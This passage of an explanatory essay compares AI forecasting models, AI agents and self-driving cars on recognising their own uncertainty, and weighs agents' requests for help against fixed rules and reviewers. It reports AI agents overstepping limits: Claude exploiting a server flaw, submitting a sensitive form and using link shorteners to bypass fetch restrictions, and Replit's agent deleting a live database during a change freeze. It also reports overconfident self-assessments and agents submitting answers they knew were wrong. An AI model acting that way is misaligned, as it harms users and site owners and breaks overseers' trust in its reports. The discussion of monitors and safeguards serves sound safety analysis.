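The error became clear only on the afternoon before landfall, when a US Air Force crew flew into the eye twice and found winds of nearly 110 knots (about 125 mph), well above the estimates from satellite images. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Otis Discussion Number 10* (2023) reported these winds about nine hours before landfall. Three hours later, the center's *Hurricane Otis Special Discussion Number 11* (2023) raised the forecast peak to 140 knots, which is Category 5.

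The aircraft's reading easily passes the first two tests, and forecasters acted on it. But it came too late to do much more than get people into stronger buildings, because evacuating a large share of a big city would probably take more than nine hours. The 25% chance came early enough to be more useful, but it was far less alarming.

### AI weather models and storms stronger than any in training

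AI weather models learn from past weather instead of calculating the physics step by step, so a storm stronger than any in their training data might be especially hard for them to forecast. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by removing strong storms from the training data of one such model, FourCastNet.

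1. They took worldwide weather data from 1979 to 2015 and deleted every sample in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Stronger cyclones have lower pressure, and this limit removed roughly Categories 3 to 5.
2. For comparison, they made a second set of the same size by deleting random samples without strong storms. They also kept the full set.
3. They trained five networks on each set from different random starting points.
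4. They tested the networks on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, starting each forecast from 51 slightly different versions of the weather.

For Hurricane Lee in 2023, nearly all of the 255 forecasts from networks trained on the full set reached pressures below 970 hPa, the study's threshold for Category 5. The networks trained on the randomly reduced set did about as well. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong storms had Lee weaken at first and then strengthen so slowly that its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. Across the 20 storms, none of these networks' forecasts reached the lowest observed pressures. The few that got down to 970 hPa did so because the calculation was becoming unstable.

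#### Did anything signal doubt?

Sun and colleagues describe the model as "giving no signal that its forecast is inaccurate". The forecasts for Lee also tested an ensemble, because they came from five separately trained networks. All five made the same mistake, so a range based on their disagreement could not have included the real storm. Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem either, because the networks trained without strong storms were about as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and storm tracks.

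A check for physical realism would not have separated the good forecasts from the bad ones. In a real cyclone, wind speed and the change in pressure towards the centre balance each other in a known way. FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance within about 200 km of the centre, and did so about as badly when the network had trained on strong storms as when it had not.

A simple novelty detector could have helped in half of the experiment. Some forecasts started when the storm was already below 988 hPa, lower than any tropical pressure in the reduced training set, so a check on starting pressure would have flagged them. The check would have to cover only the tropics, because the training set included similar pressures in storms at higher latitudes. Other forecasts started a day before the storm crossed 988 hPa, when conditions were probably still familiar and only the later development was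 new. The first clear signal would have been the storm's actual pressure dropping below the forecast about a day later. With a new forecast every six or 12 hours, there would still be days of warning for a storm far out at sea, but almost none for one like Otis.

Another possible check is for monitoring software to flag any forecast that levels off near the lowest tropical pressure in its training data, as these forecasts did. This would also flag storms that really do peak at that strength, so the check would need testing on such storms before anyone relied on it.

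The experiment is limited to one fairly old model, and it is harsher than most real cases because Sun and colleagues removed strong storms worldwide from the training data. When they removed strong storms only from the North Atlantic or only from the western Pacific, the networks could still predict intense storms there with some skill because they had learned from storms in the other ocean. A storm like Otis can therefore be unprecedented for a city but similar to storms the model has learned from elsewhere.

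### How AI hurricane forecasts have done since

AI models have since become the best hurricane forecasters in several respects. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on global weather and a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. For storms from 2023 and 2024, its five-day position forecasts were off by an average of 230 km, compared with 370 km for the leading conventional ensemble. It also predicted wind strength better than a specialised US hurricane model.

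Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that in the 2026 season to early September, DeepMind's track forecasts were more accurate than those of any other public model or the National Hurricane Center.

The model's uncertainty estimates were also good. Across the storms tested, the spread of its track forecasts roughly matched their average error, and its probabilities of rapid intensification were generally reliable. Its warnings of rapid intensification scored 0.5, up from just under 0.3 for earlier models, on a measure that divides correct warnings by the total of correct warnings, false alarms and misses. A score of 0.5 could mean, for example, catching two-thirds of such events while one warning in three is false. Forecasts of that quality would have been a much better basis for decisions than what forecasters had for Otis, although the pooled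 results do not show how the model would have handled that storm.

These results show that AI models are not always poor at forecasting extremes. They do not contradict Sun and colleagues, because WeatherNext Cyclones was trained on a long record that includes very strong storms. Its good average calibration on storms from 2023 to 2025 offers little reassurance about storms beyond that record.

Training data seems to make a large difference. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested three other AI models on 178 cyclones. The best one beat the conventional ensemble on storm position for about 90% of the 2025 storms that could be compared, but it tended to underestimate peak winds and its ensemble had calibration errors. These models were trained on gridded weather data, which blurs the strongest winds, without the separate cyclone records that WeatherNext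 Cyclones used. The paper also cites a 2026 finding that conventional models remain better at record-breaking weather.

Conventional models are therefore still useful as a check. Alet and colleagues found that their model's errors often differed more from conventional models' errors than those differed from each other. Forecasters could treat a large disagreement between the two kinds of model as a warning before the outcome is known, much as pilots can when two sensors disagree.

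A model's low stated confidence would not tell people which forecast to believe. When Hurricane Isaias approached the US Gulf Coast in October 2026, conventional models at first pointed towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). The storm hit Florida. For a storm stronger than any on record, the conventional forecast might be the better one, so the safest response is to prepare for both until the outcome is known.

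## AI agents that ask for help when they are unsure

People decide how far to rely on a forecasting model's output. An AI agent has to decide partly for itself how far to rely on its own work, because it works through many steps and the person who assigned the task may see only the result. If agents reliably stopped to ask for help when they were about to fail, that person could safely leave them unsupervised. Researchers can check whether agents do this on software tasks, because automatic tests show whether the finished code works.

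### How an agent can express doubt

The simplest method is to ask the agent to read the task, or its finished work, and estimate its chance of success, such as 72%. The agent generates this number as text, like the rest of its output, and no formula ties the number to the agent's past accuracy.

Another method is to run the same task several times and compare the results, as with the members of an ensemble. If five attempts at a database question return five different answers, at least four are wrong.

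An agent can also ask a question, such as which of two date formats the user wants. By asking, the agent expresses doubt and refers the decision to the user in one step, whereas a confidence score leads to a pause only if the system applies a threshold to it. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on incomplete instructions, counts explicit requests to the user as clarification, but not doubt that appears only in the agent's private reasoning.

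*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) trains a simple classifier to predict success from the model's internal features at the points where the agent chooses an action, rather than from what the agent says. Like Kuhn's predictor of disengagements, this classifier must be trained on earlier successes and failures.

#### Setting the threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's rule assumes that the person who answers is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) drops that assumption and also counts the cost of letting the agent continue. Suppose that asking costs L, a mistake costs E, the helper is right with probability q, and the agent's remaining work would cost C. The agent should then ask if its own chance of success p is low enough that

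p < q − L/E + C/E

In the earlier example, where a mistake is four times as bad as asking, the threshold falls from 75% to 65% if the helper is right 90% of the time and no work remains. The last term is largest at the start of a task, so an agent should ask more readily then.

Whether asking is worthwhile also depends on how many other agents need the same person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents whose questions wait for one human. When an agent has done everything it can alone but still lacks a piece of information, the best policy uses two thresholds on the number of failed searches to determine whether it should search again or ask. Software can count failed searches without asking the agent how confident it is, just as a car could count label changes.

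### Predicted and actual success on 100 software tasks

In February 2026, Kaddour and colleagues tested agents' stated confidence on 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software problems that usually require changes to several files. Three models attempted the tasks. A separate agent built on the same model then estimated the chance of success under four conditions:

- Before the work, it could read the task and the existing code but could not run or change anything.
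- During the work, it saw the steps so far when the working agent was 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through.
- After the work, it saw the finished changes.
- In another version of the review after the work, it had to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

The table shows the results before and after the work, with 95% intervals for AUROC where the paper gives them.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
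|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| AUROC after | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

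Estimates made after the work were, on average, 34 to 55 points too high. The ranking was also poor. Only one of the seven intervals is entirely above 0.5, so most of these results are compatible with chance.

For all three models, estimates made before the work ranked tasks slightly better than those made after it, even though the agent had less information beforehand. The difference was not statistically significant for any single model. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that the reviewer becomes more confident because finished code looks plausible. In one task, the agent first estimated a 45% chance of success because it did not know the exact name of a setting in another program. It raised the estimate to 82% after seeing code that looked sound, but the code failed.

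The models' predictions were usually wrong even when all three agreed. Before the work began, all three predicted the same outcome, success or failure, for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

#### Confidence that fell whatever the outcome

An agent that became less confident as its work went wrong could ask for help before finishing. Claude's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the work to 17% at the three-quarter mark, and GPT's fell from 67% to 47%.

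Confidence fell for successes as well as failures, and the averages for the two groups stayed within five points of each other. Claude's estimates fell slightly further on tasks that succeeded (46 points) than on tasks that failed (38 points), so an alarm based on falling confidence would have interrupted successful tasks slightly more often than failed ones. Gemini was a possible exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point. However, it succeeded on only 22 tasks, too few to give a precise figure.

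A fixed threshold would not have helped with Claude's late doubts. If the average estimate is 17%, at most about a quarter of the estimates can be 70% or higher. A rule that escalated everything below 70% would have interrupted at least three-quarters of the tasks, with almost no tendency to select the ones that needed help.

#### Asking for bugs

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered every model's average estimate of success. In one case, the standard reviewer gave a one-line change an 85% chance of success, but the change failed. The bug-hunting reviewer had found that another part of the program would still leave out the new information, and estimated 25%. Bug-hunting reviews cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for standard reviews.

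A reviewer can lower its estimates without learning anything about which tasks will fail. This seems to have happened with GPT, whose estimates fell by 11 points on successful tasks and 12 points on failed ones. A statistical correction of the standard estimates produced much better calibration than the search for bugs. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points on successes and 16 on failures, and Gemini's by 5 and 18, which suggests that these reviewers found real problems. With so few tasks, those differences could still be due to chance.

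#### What a 70% threshold would let through

Suppose a company accepts an agent's work unchecked whenever the estimate is at least 70%. Of the estimates for failed tasks, 72% would pass under standard review and 45% under bug-hunting review.

The three models failed about 216 times in total. Of those failures, 60 would reach a person under standard review and 119, about twice as many, under bug-hunting review. That leaves roughly 156 unchecked under standard review and 97, nearly half of the total, under bug-hunting review.

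If GPT's overconfidence were corrected, an agent that asks whenever its chance of success is under 75% would ask about nearly everything. Its estimates would average 35%, matching its actual success rate, and with an AUROC of 0.58 most of them would be close to that figure. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, even a task that scored two standard deviations above the midpoint would have only about an even chance of success. Asking that often would be right for an agent that fails two-thirds of the time, but it would save the person very little checking.

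These agents had no special training in estimating their own success, all the tasks involved code, and newer models have since replaced the three in the experiment. But *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (June 2026) found the same overconfidence with three methods of asking agents for their confidence. Its results on ranking were more encouraging, and it concludes that the scores are useful for that purpose but need correction before anyone treats them as probabilities.

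### When the instructions leave something out

AI agents fail many tasks because they lack a fact that only a person can supply. *HIL-BENCH* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice when they lack such a fact. It uses 300 tasks, half software problems and half database questions, with an average of 3.8 gaps deliberately introduced into each. Some gaps were missing information, such as a question about "quick pit stops" that didn't define "quick". Others were ambiguous or contradictory requests, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that named schools in southern California.

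The agent could call a tool that stood in for a knowledgeable colleague. If the agent asked about one of the missing facts, the tool supplied it. Otherwise, the tool replied that the question was irrelevant. The researchers kept only tasks that leading models could usually solve with full information but almost never without it.

Models passed 75% to 89% of the tasks when they were given all the facts at the start, but only 4% to 24% when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask. In the table, a task counts as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

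| Model | Database: full information | Database: must ask | Database: gaps found | Software: full information | Software: must ask | Software: gaps found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 67% | 2% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 67% | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 69% | 9% | 35% |

Part of this drop comes from the test's design, because an agent has to fill every gap to pass. An agent with an independent 61% chance of finding each of four gaps would find all four in only 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it would have a 36% chance of finding all four at least once, which is close to Claude's 39% on the database questions. Even an agent that found 90% of the gaps would find all four in only about two-thirds of its attempts. The share of gaps found is therefore a fairer measure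 of judgement than the pass rate, but every model still missed most of the gaps in the software tasks.

The tool was also stricter than most colleagues. It rejected broad questions and filled only one gap per question, even if the question covered two. Still, only 26% to 57% of the models' questions were relevant to the gaps, depending on the model and type of task.

Agents usually could not find the gaps from the request alone. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude the database questions without access to the databases, it found 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it had access. A single confidence check before the work starts would therefore miss most problems of this kind.

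#### Failing to notice, or noticing and carrying on

The two GPT models mostly failed to notice the gaps in their tasks. They asked between 1.0 and 1.8 questions per task, less than half the average number of gaps. When asked to find mentorship badges in a database, GPT-5.4 searched for badges of any kind, apparently without detecting that it had changed the task. The option to ask made little difference to how these models failed, because they rarely considered it.

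Trinh and colleagues examined 20 database tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 had failed by pursuing the wrong goal or inventing information. In nine, it had recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. It had no way to ask for help in those runs, which makes this less surprising. But in a similar set of 20 failures where it could ask, it still submitted eight answers despite clear evidence that they were wrong. Both samples are small, and another language model sorted the failures, with spot checks by people.

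An agent may record a problem and carry on without anything acting on the warning, as happened when Uber's software labelled the pedestrian "other". Monitoring software could look for such statements and pause the agent. If the agent never detects the problem, there is no warning to trigger a threshold. Written reasoning is also imperfect evidence of doubt. Anthropic concluded in September 2026 that it had relied too heavily on Claude's statements about its beliefs, and found weak evidence that some statements were more confident than the model's internal state.

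#### Can training fix it?

The main reply to this pessimism comes from the same study, in which Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller open model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that addressed a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it earned up to one more point for the share of gaps it had found. Even without that final reward, asking raises the expected score whenever a question has more than a 25% chance of addressing a gap, so the scheme deliberately favours asking.

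After training on 120 tasks, the model found more gaps, asked a higher proportion of relevant questions and passed more of the 30 tasks kept for testing. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and training on software tasks improved its questions on database tasks, though by less. This suggests that the model learned something general about recognising missing information.

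But every task in the benchmark contains gaps, so these results do not show how often the trained model would interrupt someone whose instructions were complete. *CLEAT* (2026) tested another trained agent on both vague and complete instructions. The agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask for about 84% of all instructions. The vague instructions were vague from the start, which makes the problem easier than gaps that appear halfway through a task.

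Training can improve stated confidence too. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded a small model for confidence estimates that matched outcomes. In two simulated text environments, its early estimates became useful for predicting which tasks it would fail, and it completed as many tasks as before. Results in a simulated online shop were inconclusive because the agent seldom succeeded there.

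The improvement was mostly in telling hard tasks from easy ones, and didn't reliably extend to telling which attempt at the same task would fail. Such an agent could hand over difficult tasks at the start, but might give no warning when something unexpected made it fail at a task it usually completes.

### Newer models and everyday use

Later models have done better at finding gaps. GPT-5.5 found 53% of those in Trinh and colleagues' tasks, up from 25% for GPT-5.4. Its pass rate rose from 9% to 29% overall and from 1% to 32% on the software tasks. Claude Opus 4.7's overall pass rate was 27%, only slightly higher than Opus 4.6's 24%. The GPT results show that this ability can change quickly between releases, but GPT-5.5 still missed nearly half of the gaps.

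A good result can also hide an agent's failure to ask for clarification. *EgoUseBench* (2026) gave agents images from a person's point of view and asked them to choose items on websites, sometimes with an ambiguous request. Four recent models succeeded in 78 of 112 runs. In 69 of those successes, the agent chose while at least two interpretations were still possible. It received a clarifying answer in only three.

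Guessing with a 70% success rate does less harm on average than asking, as long as a wrong choice is less than about 3.3 times as harmful as an unnecessary question. Guessing may therefore be reasonable for an item that the user can easily put back. But someone who looked only at the successes would think that the agents had understood the requests, and might then trust them with a purchase that is hard to reverse.

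#### What users report

Anthropic's field data on Claude Code are more encouraging. The agent stopped for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and its stops increased faster than interruptions did as tasks became more complex. The most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. It stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13% of cases, to request missing credentials or access in 12%, and to get approval before an action in 11%.

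These figures cover only the times when Claude stopped. When people interrupted Claude, their most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Claude probably should have asked for help before some of those interruptions, but others corrected ordinary mistakes. Claude itself classified the reasons. Anthropic also trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, so its pauses may partly reflect a general habit of asking on difficult tasks.

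User complaints suggest that agents ask too few questions. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) reports 6,623 descriptions, in Reddit posts, of agents failing to act as users expected. The agent took a consequential action without asking in 276 of them (4.2%) and asked unnecessarily in 81 (1.2%). Another 3.6% described an agent that expressed more certainty than it should have, and 13 of the 17 people who rated this problem in a follow-up survey had experienced it.

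Reddit posts are a poor guide to how common a problem is. How often a problem appeared there was unrelated to how many survey participants had experienced it. The posts may also understate how often agents fail to ask when they should, because users see every unnecessary question but may never learn that the agent should have asked one.

### Unintended actions on real websites

An agent can also do something it shouldn't while correctly estimating its chance of success. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes such behaviour by Claude, in some cases on websites run by US government agencies. Anthropic sorts the cases into four categories:

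- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages

Anthropic says the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less severe than the security incidents it reported in July and September.

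The categories describe what Claude did, including working around restrictions, regardless of whether it expressed doubt. They don't show whether its confidence was low beforehand. Anthropic also gives less detail about each case than usual, to avoid exposing weaknesses in the organisations' systems.

Even a perfectly calibrated estimate of success might not have stopped these actions. An agent could correctly estimate a 95% chance that a shortened link will fetch the page. Working around a restriction usually makes the agent more likely to complete the task, so a threshold on the chance of success would encourage it to continue. The agent would need to estimate separately whether the user and the website's owner would allow the action.

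In two of the categories, the obstacle itself (a request for a token or a limit on fetching pages) was a usable sign that the agent had reached a boundary, however confident it was. The field data show that Claude Code sometimes stops to ask for missing credentials or access, but not how often it looks for a workaround instead. The sensitive form is harder, because a form that accepts whatever the agent types gives no sign that submitting it would be wrong.

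Records of agent failures often lack evidence about whether the agent was unsure. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 695 incidents from two public databases and note that such databases are especially inconsistent in recording how people and AI systems interact. In one incident, in July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a business's live database during a freeze on changes, then reported that it had acted without permission. That admission does not show that the agent had any doubt before the deletion, when pausing would have saved the data.

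*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded to its own cases by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. This response did not depend on Claude becoming better at recognising when it was unsure.

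## External triggers and fixed rules as the alternative

A fixed rule is a limit that applies however confident the system is, such as a map boundary, a speed cap or a required approval. Anthropic imposed one when it cut off live web access for its evaluations. An external trigger responds to events as they happen, but relies on something other than the system's own confidence, such as a second sensor, a separate program or a person watching. Two examples are the comparison of the A330's three sensors and the wheel-speed check that stopped the Cruise car.

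A fixed rule needs no warning time because it keeps the system out of a situation, but someone has to anticipate that situation. An external trigger can respond to a situation no one anticipated, if it works quickly enough and can stop the system.

### Why Uber's limits did nothing in Tempe

An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to drive. According to the NTSB, Uber limited testing around Tempe to 45 mph and to city and rural roads, and excluded highways, heavy rain and snow, but set no limit on darkness. The software enforced the map boundary, since an operator could switch it on only along a route that Uber had already mapped. Uber left the operator to enforce the weather limits.

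A map boundary is a dependable rule because applying it requires only the car's location. It keeps the car off roads whose lanes and traffic signals haven't been mapped, even if the software would have driven there with high confidence.

The Tempe crash happened within Uber's limits on roads, speed and weather. The car was travelling just under 45 mph on a mapped 11.2-mile test loop, and the road was dry and street-lit. The failure came from how the software handled a person crossing away from a crosswalk, which those limits did not cover. A ban on night driving would have kept the car off the road that evening, but darkness is a doubtful explanation for the crash, since the lidar detected the woman 5.2 seconds before impact.

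A lower speed cap would have had a better chance. At 25 mph, under the same braking limits as in the earlier calculation, the car could have stopped in about 16 metres instead of 42. It would also have carried less than a third of the energy into any collision. A speed cap reduces the harm even from failures that nobody listed, whereas a map boundary or weather limit only helps in the conditions it was written for. A lower cap also makes travel slower, and a car doing 25 mph on a 45 mph road is a hazard to the traffic behind it.

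Two external triggers could also have stopped the car. One was Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking, which Uber had switched off. The NTSB concluded that this removed a layer of protection that Uber had not fully replaced. The other was the operator, whose long distraction the NTSB called a typical effect of "automation complacency", in which people pay less attention to a machine that usually works.

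### Waymo's freeway suspension

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, shows how a limit can be imposed after a failure. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones on 11 and 19 April 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made some operational changes. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. It recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles, began updating it in mid-June and started to return to freeways on 25 June.

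The recall report attributes the May incidents to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A confidence monitor would not necessarily flag the first failure, because the software can miss a closure without registering any uncertainty. In the second, the software recognises the closure but drives in anyway, which is a bad choice between hazards. A ban on freeway driving prevents both errors.

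The problem continued after the software update. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for self-driving cars, barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A DMV spokesperson quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* called the cars' freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones.

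Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. It continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, who again provided an external trigger. Waymo said that the Route 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries and described the episodes as "largely isolated". That description is hard to accept because 13 cars had entered closed freeway zones in April and May.

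Deciding when to lift the ban was harder than imposing it. Waymo had returned to freeways in June because it believed its new software had fixed the problem, and the Burlingame incursion happened 19 weeks later. The DMV now wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

A narrower rule could bar cars only from closures that highway agencies have planned. Waymo had already made changes in the summer to identify these in advance. A list of planned closures doesn't depend on the car recognising cones, but it misses emergency work and any closure that moves or starts early.

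California has also created a trigger for emergencies. Under the rules described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), local emergency officials can now declare an area off limits to self-driving cars, and companies must direct their fleets to leave within two minutes of being notified. This trigger can work even if no car has detected anything wrong, but only after an official has learned of the emergency and drawn the boundary.

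### Who stops the car first?

Safety drivers in test cars are also external triggers, and California has published counts of their takeovers. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation, analysed the disengagements that companies reported to the state.

| Year | Begun by the system | Begun by the human driver | Human share |
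|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 937 | 7,279 | 89% |
| 2023 | 1,087 | 5,495 | 84% |

The 2023 counts add up to 20 more than the total in the study, which is too small a discrepancy to matter.

People therefore began more than five times as many of these stops as the software did, but that ratio doesn't measure how many more failures they detected. When a driver takes over early, we can't know whether the software would have asked for help a second later. Companies told their drivers to take over if they had any doubt, so many of the human stops were precautions. The counts also omit every failure that neither the driver nor the software stopped.

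The reports are also uneven. Apple alone submitted 73% of them in 2022 and 49% in 2023, so its testing habits dominate the totals. Each company used its own definition of a reportable takeover. Waymo, for example, simulated what would have happened if the driver had not intervened, and left out the cases that would have ended harmlessly.

Khan and colleagues summarise an earlier study that measures successful self-escalation more directly. In more than 2,500 reports from 2021, the software correctly handed over control by itself, without creating a hazard, in about 8% of disengagements. Nobody knows what share of all potential failures these cases represent.

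California has since dropped the measure. The California DMV's last release under the old rules, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), warns against using the reports to compare companies and notes that commercially deployed cars were exempt. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the old reports mixed precautionary and routine takeovers with real problems and so gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies must now report takeovers that follow a system failure, along with hard braking and driverless cars that become immobilised. The new data should show more clearly the problems that unnecessary stops cause.

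#### Checking each takeover against the logs

*Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests of a Prototypical Open-Source Level 4 Autonomous* (Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a research vehicle that drove 236 km on public roads in September 2025, using modified open-source software. People took control 30 times, and the researchers examined the car's logs after each takeover. The study counted only human takeovers because the software could not detect when it was operating outside its limits.

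In 24 of the 30 cases, the logs showed a real fault or limitation, such as losing track of an object or getting stuck behind a parked vehicle. The other six were false alarms by an over-cautious driver. That is about one false alarm per hour of automated driving, whereas the threshold for the driving ensembles described earlier implied 3.6 per hour. Four in five alarms were real, compared with one in 112 in the earlier example of a rare failure.

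Most of that advantage comes from how often this car failed. When a real problem occurs every ten kilometres, a driver has plenty of reason to stay alert and most alarms will be justified. In a car that fails once in 100,000 km, a much higher share of the same driver's alarms would probably be false, and the driver would find it much harder to keep watching.

### Approvals, limits and reviewers for software agents

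Rules for software agents mainly apply to types of action. A company can require a person's approval before an agent does anything irreversible, such as deleting records, sending a payment or emailing a customer. An agent that is 99% sure it is right still has to wait for approval.

Spending and access limits work without a person's involvement. If an agent's account holds $200, the agent can't lose more than $200, however badly it misjudges a purchase. The limit has to apply to total spending, because ten purchases of $50 would all pass a cap of $100 per purchase. Access limits restrict which files, databases and websites the agent can reach.

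These limits are much stronger when software enforces them. Replit's agent could delete a live database during a freeze on changes only because it still had permission to do so. Removing that permission would have enforced the freeze however the agent interpreted it.

Independent review is an external trigger. A second person or program examines each proposed action and can block it. The reviewer can judge cases that no list covers, but can also be wrong.

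#### What approvals cost

Asking for approval only before irreversible actions should cause few interruptions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* estimated that 0.8% of the agent actions it studied were irreversible, which would mean eight requests per 1,000 actions. The estimate relies on Claude's own classification of the actions. A company that handles payments would see a higher share of irreversible actions.

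Requests for approval before ordinary actions are much more common, and they lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because nearly all of them are harmless. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 93% of its permission requests. Someone who approved everything without reading would therefore behave almost the same as the average user, though the figure alone doesn't prove fatigue, since most of the requests may have deserved approval.

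Changes in users' behaviour are better evidence. In the same autonomy study, new users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving every step to watching and stepping in. This saves effort, but they risk becoming complacent, as Uber's operator did.

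Anthropic reported in 2025 that confining Claude Code to chosen files and network connections cut permission requests by 84% in the company's own use. The agent can work within those boundaries without asking because they limit the harm it can do. The requests that people still have to read are more likely to matter.

A program can also review requests. In 2026 Anthropic tested a reviewing model that blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded what its user allowed. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. If one action in 10,000 exceeds what the user allowed, a million actions would produce 83 correct blocks and about 4,000 false ones, so about one block in 49 would be justified. That many false blocks may be acceptable when the agent can try another method after a block, but not if every block goes to a person.

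### How much two safeguards catch together

Companies can use both methods. Suppose an agent's requests for help catch 40% of its failures and a fixed rule catches 50%. If the two are independent, together they miss 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of failures. If they aren't, they could miss anywhere from 10% to 50%, depending on how many of the same failures both catch.

Of every 100 failures, the agent escalates 40 and the rule catches 50. Together they miss 10 at best, if they catch none of the same failures, and 50 at worst, if the rule catches all 40 that the agent escalates.

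| Overlap between the misses | Failures that both miss | Share of the agent's misses that the rule catches |
|---|---|---|
| As small as possible | 10% | 83% |
| Independent | 30% | 50% |
| As large as possible | 50% | 17% |

The last column is the one to measure before adding a safeguard, because a rule that catches half of all failures may still be nearly useless if the agent would have reported those failures anyway.

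The agent and the rule are likely to miss many of the same failures when some failures are harder to detect than others. Suppose half the failures are easy to detect and half are hard. The agent catches 70% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, an average of 40%. The rule catches 80% and 20%, an average of 50%. Even if their detections are independent within each group, both miss 6% of the easy failures and 72% of the hard ones, or 39% overall. If the rule instead caught 20% of the easy failures and 80% of the hard ones, both would miss only 21% overall.

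#### Why shared models and data increase the overlap

A reviewer built on the same model as the agent was trained on the same data, so it probably lacks the same facts and rates the same wrong answers as plausible. Using a different model does not guarantee independence either. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, three different models usually made the same wrong prediction about whether the agent would succeed.

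Seven Waymo cars made the same kind of error on the same day, because they ran the same software and met similar conditions. If a second Waymo car had been used to check the first one's decision to enter the closed lanes, it might well have produced the same decision.

Two safeguards can also fail together because they share information. If the reviewer reads the agent's explanation of why an action is safe, a mistake in it may mislead the reviewer as well as the agent. Anthropic therefore showed its reviewing model the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. That removes one source of shared error, although the reviewer was still a Claude model and might share others.

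Fixed rules largely avoid this problem. A spending cap doesn't use the agent's training data, and the failures it misses have little to do with what the agent believes. But the people who write the rules can have the same blind spots as the people who build the system. At Uber, neither the software nor the operating limits accounted for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks.

False alarms also add up. If an agent's requests and a separate rule each interrupt 5% of tasks that would have gone well, together they interrupt between 5% and 10% of those tasks. The total is highest when their false alarms overlap least, even though minimal overlap between their misses is good for safety.

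### The case against rules

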